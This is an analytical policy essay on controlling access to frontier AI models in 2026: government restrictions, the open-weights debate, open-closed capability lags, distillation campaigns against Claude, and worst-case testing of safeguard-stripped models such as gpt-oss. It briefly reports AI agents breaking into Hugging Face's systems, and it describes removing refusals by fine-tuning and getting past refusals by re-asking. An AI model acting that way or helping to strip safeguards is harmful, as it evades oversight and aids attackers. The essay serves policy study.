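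On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100, many of them existing Glasswing members. The organisations' foreign employees could use the model too, but companies not on the list still needed a licence. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else.

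The same day, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked the company to start with a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a tighter arrangement, in which the government approved the roughly 20 companies given access. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the norm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was reasonable but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

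The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised officials early access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said that the administration had given OpenAI its approval after further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

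A White House official told Axios that the government had not given OpenAI permission, because companies do not need any. That matches the executive order. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to go along with a voluntary request. Informal control is also hard to challenge, because if officials never formally grant or refuse permission, an excluded customer may have no decision to take to court.

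The government thus avoided many of the constraints a licensing law would normally impose, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. It still faced some checks. Both companies objected in public, reporters obtained the letter, and the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days. The episode also shows the benefit of keeping weights closed, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and bring it back with a stricter filter. But if a regulator can control users' access in this way, someone can also abuse that power.

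Closed weights can also help a company restrain a government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that Anthropic sued, that an appeals court refused to pause the label in April, and that another judge blocked a wider ban on government use of the models. If the weights had been public, the military could have run the models without asking. The Pentagon objected that a private company should not dictate what a government does in an emergency. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to officials who choose a company's customers without clear legal authority.

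### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

In July the dispute shifted to open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

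Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They made the usual case for open weights, including lower costs, more competition and customer control, and admitted that developers lose control of weights after release. But they objected that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The events of June are good evidence for this, though the letter does not mention them.

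The signatories asked the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They wanted laws that target unlawful copying without restricting ordinary distillation. They did not ask for compulsory tests before release.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. The later copy on Microsoft's website has the same text and more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, the chip maker AMD, SpaceX and many cloud companies, but not Anthropic.

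Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as their developers intend.

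Amodei proposed three measures instead. First, the United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling, because training the strongest models takes enormous computing power. Second, it should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a laboratory get better results from the chips it has. Third, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thought such agreement was possible for biological weapons.

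Amodei accepted the letter's points about competition and customer control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects wide access to help attackers more, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He wants tests to settle such questions, but testing a model before release can only show how much it helps with an attack. Whether society could defend itself also depends on things like vaccine factories and how quickly hospitals update their software, so officials would have to study those separately.

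His first two measures also do little about concentration inside the United States. They may keep the strongest models from an authoritarian government, but they leave those models with the few companies that already have them and the officials who can pressure those companies.

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model and would lose customers under stricter export controls. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave earn money by renting out machines to run these models. Investors want cheap models for the start-ups they fund, and companies such as Uber and Pinterest, which also signed, want to pay less for AI. OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models but can tolerate open ones. OpenAI publishes some itself, though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had earlier described it warning policymakers about the risks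 of powerful ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. It would benefit directly from weaker Chinese competitors and less distillation. These interests are a good reason to check each side's evidence, but they do not show which side is right.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow and that would eliminate start-ups and open models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks compared a new regulator to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints.

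In August, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". The story is weak evidence because there is no recording or named witness to support it.

Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending. Anthropic's record gives him some support, since Axios reports that it endorsed a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties for violations, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Kahn also doubts that regulation must end competition, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants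 despite its food-safety rules, though he concedes that big chains can comply more easily.

Exemptions for small companies do not fully answer Sacks, because a company with little revenue can still publish a very capable model. Mandatory testing would affect that company very differently from Anthropic. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter and try again, as Anthropic did in June. A developer of open weights cannot rely on a filter that users can remove, so it may have to remove the capability from the model or withhold the model. The test is meant to have that effect when a model is dangerous, but if the tests are too strict or the established companies write them, the rule becomes regulatory capture. Legislators can reduce that risk by having people who don't work for any developer set the pass mark, publishing it in advance, and letting developers appeal a failure.

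### Whether open weights disperse power

Sacks wrote that Amodei opposes distributing the best AI because it is too powerful, and that Sacks and his allies oppose centralising it for the same reason. Publishing weights only partly addresses concentration because, as Amodei pointed out, people still need computing power to train and run open models. Amodei has an interest in this argument, but it follows from how the models work.

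The brain estimate that Davidson and colleagues use shows why. The number of copies an organisation can run depends on its computing power. If a company could run a million copies of a model, a university with a thousandth of its computing power could run only a thousand, even with identical weights. Publishing the weights would give both the same quality of help, but the company would get a thousand times as much. The company could also have a better, unpublished model.

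Control over the next model also stays concentrated. A developer that has published one model's weights may withhold those of its next, and Dawn reports that Meta, once a vocal supporter of open models, has stepped back. Chips come from a few suppliers, and by pressuring cloud companies, a government could still reach everyone who rents machines to run the largest open models.

Public weights spread some kinds of power, because people with enough hardware no longer need the developer's permission to use or study the model. A customer who can switch to an open model can also bargain for better terms on a closed one. Customers were already moving before June, when the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the forwarding service OpenRouter was 33%, down from 55% in January, according to Dawn. The American order came too late to explain most of that fall, and lower prices are a likelier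 cause.

Britain's response to the June restrictions suggests that, even with published weights, a country that wants independence from foreign developers has to pay for machines and skilled people. Kahn relays a Financial Times report that the British government is assessing how much losing access to the leading American models would hurt the country. In response to that risk, the government points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI.

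The table compares which rules still apply to whom under each form of access, assuming that the law puts duties such as testing and incident reporting on developers and hosts, and that ordinary criminal law applies to everyone.

| Actor | Internal use only | Vetted access | General API | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's leaders | Only duties that cover internal use; outsiders see little | The same, plus contracts and duties to customers | The same, plus duties towards the public; many users can notice faults | Duties before release; afterwards no control over other people's copies |
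| Insiders | Company controls and criminal law | The same | The same | No need to steal this model, but the same rules for unpublished ones |
| Vetted customers | No access | Contract, monitoring and loss of access, though often fewer safeguards | The same terms as other users, unless they have a special version | Licence terms and laws on use; no monitoring of private copies |
| Ordinary users | No access | No access | Terms of service, monitoring and loss of access | Licence terms and laws on use; no monitoring of private copies |
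| Government that controls access | Courts and legislature, if they learn what it is doing | The same, plus complaints from excluded customers | The same, plus public attention if it cuts off a service | Courts and legislature; no power to recall copies, and no need for the developer's consent to use one |
| Thief with the weights | Criminal law, if anyone finds and can reach the thief | The same | The same | Nothing left to steal |

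## Estimate how long a restriction would hold

Keeping a model's weights private restricts access to its abilities only until another developer publishes a model that can do the same things, which has usually taken months rather than years. Rivals can train a comparable model, distil one from the closed model's answers, or wait until better methods and cheaper chips make training affordable. They might also steal the weights. Anyone who wants to restrict a model should therefore estimate how long the restriction would hold and whether that is long enough for the people who have to prepare.

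### The measured open-closed lag

The open-closed lag is the time between when a capability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. It has varied a lot. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* But the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

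More recent estimates use broader tests. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models* also lists a result from a separate index for cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

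| Source and period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
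| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

For its 2026 average, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the best open-weight model available by then. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days since. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and requiring the open model to score higher outright would make the average lag six months.

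AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to technically trained beginners to those for experts with over ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, matched a closed model that was five months older.

AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leaders in hacking when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI treats the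 network tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and they include no defenders who fight back.

These figures don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The general lag rose by a month, but the second period covers only five months. The cyber lag fell between AISI's two rounds. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range, but it comes from different tests. A policymaker can reasonably plan for a lag of four to eight months in cyber and should expect to revise that estimate.

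### Why a benchmark lag may misstate the danger

Developers of open models may tune them to public benchmarks more heavily than closed developers do, which would make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, as on public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, and an index cannot include models that no outsider has tested.

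The lag is also backward-looking. It gives the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, which may be very different from the time open developers will need to match today's best closed model. Suppose closed and open models both gain one point a month on some test, with open models four points behind. The lag is four months. If a new closed model then jumps six points overnight, the lag measured the next day will still be four months, but open models will need ten months to reach the new level.

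Something like this may have happened in April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws.

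An average over many subjects can also hide a wide gap in one of them. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 led a public ranking for web-interface programming when its weights came out in late July 2026, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found K3 far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release.

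Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Researchers who want to keep their test questions private often run open models through outside hosts, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that a host may run a model badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

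Attackers also care about whether a model will help them and what that costs. AISI's testers met few refusals, and when V4-Pro did refuse a task, asking again a few times was enough. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices. For the price of one run on Opus, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times, though each run would probably get less far. A criminal might well prefer the weaker model if the stronger one refuses or its developer closes his account.

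None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI says its results cannot be carried over to other abilities. Some dangerous abilities may not appear first in the largest models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A restriction on the best general models might not delay a small specialised model.

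### Why abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why an ability would spread even if nobody published or stole a model. In their account, a developer invests i dollars in computing power. The available hardware determines how many operations that money buys, which they write as f_h(i). The available training methods, f_a, determine how well a model trained with those operations performs. The performance p is therefore

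p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let each developer get better performance for the same money.

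A restriction weakens as training gets cheaper, and a rough calculation shows how quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. By Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figure, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. Together, these trends cut the cost of that performance to about a quarter each year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, so at this rate an equally good model would cost $25 million after one year, about $6 million after two and $1.6 million after three.

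Meanwhile, the leading developers use the same improvements, spend more each year and increasingly keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest developers to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else to acquire them later. The two dangers in access policy can therefore exist at once, because small groups get last year's abilities while only a few firms have the newest ones.

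The leaders' advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. If attackers' models reach the same ceiling as the best closed models, defenders lose the advantage in quality that many people hope will protect them, and their remaining advantage is that they can run more copies. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even this would be enough in biology, where a very good model might not find a cure for something a weaker model helped to design.

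The fall in the computing power needed to train a model cannot by itself explain a lag of only four months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, Kimi K2.5 should have needed about 40% less than GPT-5, but by these estimates it needed 91% less. Moonshot AI's researchers may have found unusually good methods, tuned the model to the tests, or trained it on a stronger model's answers.

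### Distillation and the 2026 accusations

Training a model on a stronger model's answers saves a developer much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, though it doesn't give the developer the stronger model's weights or an exact copy. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

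OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, as Govrin recounts. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of doing it on an industrial scale. Anthropic claimed that they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on access from certain regions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

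The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. A usage limit on each account would therefore do little against a company with thousands of accounts. VPN Central reports that the traffic came through resellers of Claude access, which mixed these requests with ordinary ones.

Distillation is known to work, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when a developer has permission. Anthropic's claim that these three companies controlled the accounts is an allegation. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* both attribute the figures to Anthropic. According to VPN Central, Anthropic identified the companies by matching internet addresses, payment patterns and data about individual researchers. Such evidence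 can be strong, but outsiders would need Anthropic's records to check it.

Even if Anthropic has identified the right companies, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. Govrin finds it telling that Kimi K3 scores close to the models it supposedly copied, but a laboratory working independently could reach similar scores. The accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also compete with these companies. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that both were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the July letter.

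Anthropic's countermeasures include software that recognises suspicious requests, stricter checks on new accounts and data sharing with other laboratories, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, xskill's Russian summary of Anthropic's post. These can make distillation slower and more expensive. But MiniMax reportedly moved almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so detection has to be very fast to protect a new model.

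Filters against harmful requests may also help here. According to The Decoder's headline on Kimi K3, distillation could explain the model's weakness in cyberattacks. If K3 did learn from closed models, it may be weak there because it could not learn from answers they refused to give. This is speculation, but it gives developers a reason to keep their filters strict even when they think most users asking for such answers are harmless.

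The surest protection against distillation is to let fewer people use the model. Someone distilling a model through a general API can hide among millions of ordinary users. Vetted access leaves far fewer users to hide among, and internal use leaves none. Each reduction in access should make a restriction last longer, but it also means fewer people can use the model's abilities.

### The hardware needed to run public weights

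Even after an open model is released, people may lack the hardware to run it. Govrin describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model anyone had released. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, often has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 18 of them. The table shows how this changes if the user stores each weight more precisely. It assumes a rent of $2 per chip per hour, derived from Seger and colleagues' 2023 estimate for Llama 2.

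| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | $140 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | $70 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | $36 |

In practice the user needs more than this, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Someone who rents servers with eight accelerators each would need at least three servers. Their 24 accelerators would cost $48 an hour in total.

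Few individuals own that much hardware, but they could rent it for $48 an hour. At that price, a curious person with $1,000 could run K3 for about 21 hours, and a violent group with $50,000 could run it for about six weeks. Either would also need someone who can spread a model over several machines, and a cloud provider that accepts them as a customer. Public weights of this size are therefore most useful to companies, states and well-organised groups that can rent or buy many chips. Everyone else will probably use K3 through a host.

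This obstacle also fades with time. K3 will not fit on a home computer, but a smaller model may later do the same work. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, groups that can rent a cluster may get a restricted ability after four to seven months, and people with a good gaming computer may get it within about a year. A regulator worried about a foreign intelligence service should therefore plan for four to seven months. One worried about isolated individuals may have up to about a year, unless somebody offers them the larger model through a host that doesn't check its customers.

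### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that misuse is a real danger but thinks that proposals to block the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards, would fail. She distinguishes rules for the most advanced models, whatever their abilities, from rules for a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid. The most advanced models need huge clusters of chips, which a government can find, but a fixed ability becomes cheaper to achieve every year. A government trying to contain that ability would have to watch more and more people and would still catch fewer of them.

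Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality the amount needed has not fallen that way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that they still took a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy. By contrast, people can copy model weights at almost no cost.

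She proposes using the delay instead of trying to make it permanent. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time between a clear warning that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. During the buffer, a government could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, stockpile protective equipment or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar "critical period" and object to publishing the weights of the most advanced models because publication ends that period at once. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, arguing that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

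Suppose defenders need twelve months to secure a country's hospitals against a new kind of cyberattack, and open models become able to carry it out four to seven months after closed ones. If work begins on the day the closed model appears, the defenders will be five to eight months late. If officials take two months to learn of the danger and find the money, they will be seven to ten months late. Restricting the closed model's weights would still be worthwhile, but it would not give defenders enough time.

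The government could close the gap by starting earlier. Toner's buffer begins with a clear forecast, which can come before the closed model is released. If developers tested unfinished models and told officials what they expected, a warning five to eight months before that release would give defenders their twelve months. Toner thinks OpenAI had already given such a warning for biology when it wrote that its models were close to helping beginners create known biological threats.

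The government could also try to delay open models, and Toner supports limited efforts to do so. To achieve a delay of five to eight months, it would have to restrict the developers likely to publish next, and most leading open models now come from China. A country that restricted only its own developers could face all the drawbacks of the restriction and gain little or no time.

Finally, the defenders could do the most important work first. In four to seven months they could finish between a third and a little over half of a twelve-month programme, but they may prevent much more than half of the harm if they begin with the systems whose failure would kill people. They also need access to the closed model during this time to find their own weaknesses. If the developer excludes them, the restriction delays attackers without helping anyone prepare.

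People disagree about whether defenders can move fast enough. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, so open models can also help defenders move faster. But in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A software company that takes weeks to deliver a fix after publishing it now gives attackers time to build an attack from it, even if the next closed model is restricted.

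A buffer can also end early. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case no restriction on new models would help. Defenders might also face several new dangers at once. If a new one appeared every six months and each took twelve months to prepare for, they would always be working on two.

A restriction should have a review date because its protection runs out. Once open models have the same ability, keeping one company's weights private no longer stops attackers from getting it, but still denies those weights to researchers and small firms. An official who sets a restriction on cyber grounds in 2026 could schedule the first review after four months and hold it sooner if a new open model performs unexpectedly well.

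## Test what the model can do without its safeguards

Before officials restrict a model's weights or let a restriction lapse, testers have to find out how dangerous the model is. If the model will stay closed, they can test the version customers will use, with its refusals and filters in place. That isn't enough when the weights will be public, because users can remove the refusals and filters. A capable attacker will use the most dangerous model he can make from the weights, so testers have to make and test that model first.

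Developers of open models have usually published how often the model refuses harmful requests, which is easier to measure. Mistral's figure for Large 4 is 96.6%. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that such figures describe only the model as released. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the security company Alice reported that the safeguards on some open models could be removed within ten minutes. Many users don't have to remove safeguards themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, refer to thousands of text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable them.

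### A worst-case test in five steps

Worst-case testing measures what an attacker could turn a model into. A developer or regulator can organise it as follows.

1. Choose the harm and the attacker. The developer names a harm, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon, and specifies the attacker's skills, time and budget, for example with a profile like Zhang's.
2. Set the stopping threshold. Before anyone has seen a result, the developer writes down which result would stop the release.
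3. Build the strongest modified version. Testers spend the attacker's budget on making the model as dangerous as they can, and give it the tools that he would have, such as a web browser.
4. Compare it with other models. Running the same tests on the best closed models indicates how close the modified model comes to the most capable systems. Running them on existing open models indicates how much the release would add to what people can already do.
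5. Let outsiders review the work. People who don't work for the developer check the attacker profile, the threshold and the results, and run some of the tests themselves.

A developer that picks the threshold afterwards can put it just above the model's score.

Passing even a fair test does not prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic had kept that model closed, it could at least monitor how people used it.

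### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

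In biology, High means that a model gives beginners meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, so an open model could realistically reach that level too.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, data about the harmful field and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power. They assumed he could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker is richer than most criminals and violent groups, though a state could outspend him.

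The testers first made a version of the model that refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

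The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking o3. They also tested the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
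| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
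| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The long-answer test is the best evidence that testers need to modify a model before judging it. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the release version would have missed that an attacker could modify the model to outscore the experts on this test. But the modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the testers had trained it specifically for that.

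The extra training made little difference in hacking because the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, since nobody sees the failures. But hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live network would probably be detected.

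OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues conceded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but thought it did not significantly raise the limit of what models could do.

### How much the gpt-oss test proves

The test assumed a much stronger attacker than refusal-rate tests do, and some of its flaws exaggerate the danger. For example, the testers modified gpt-oss but not the other open models, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead.

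Other limitations make the tests understate what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues write that their training data were small and incomplete, and included no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and did not put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed from the model's training data. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, so a score on them, high or low, doesn't prove whether a beginner could make one.

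The second of OpenAI's questions also has no clear threshold, because Wallace and colleagues did not define "significantly" with a number. They did not count a lead of three to five points over DeepSeek R1 as significant. If every developer applies the same standard, ten releases could each improve on the last by four points, and open models would gain 40 points without any release counting as significant. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

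Finally, OpenAI chose the attacker to simulate and the standard to measure against, and judged the result. SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests, and outside groups including the testing organisation METR commented on the work, but none of them could stop the release. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was close to other models of its time, but readers have to rely much more on OpenAI's judgement for the claim that it was below High.

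Other developers have published far less. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, counting one family per organisation. Six of the reports mention removing unsafe material from the training data. Only the gpt-oss report covers tests on a modified model, and none mentions training to resist modification. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, but officials cannot rely on unpublished tests.

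### Meta's finding about Muse Spark

Meta reached a more worrying result in 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the Muse Spark model as "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards are applied, because Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Muse Spark did much better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. According to Fortune (2026), Meta launched the model in April without publishing its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

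Meta then added safeguards and lowered its rating to "moderate or lower". With the safeguards, the Meta AI app refused 98% of requests in one test on dangerous biology. But several of them, such as monitoring users for persistent misuse, work only while Meta runs the model.

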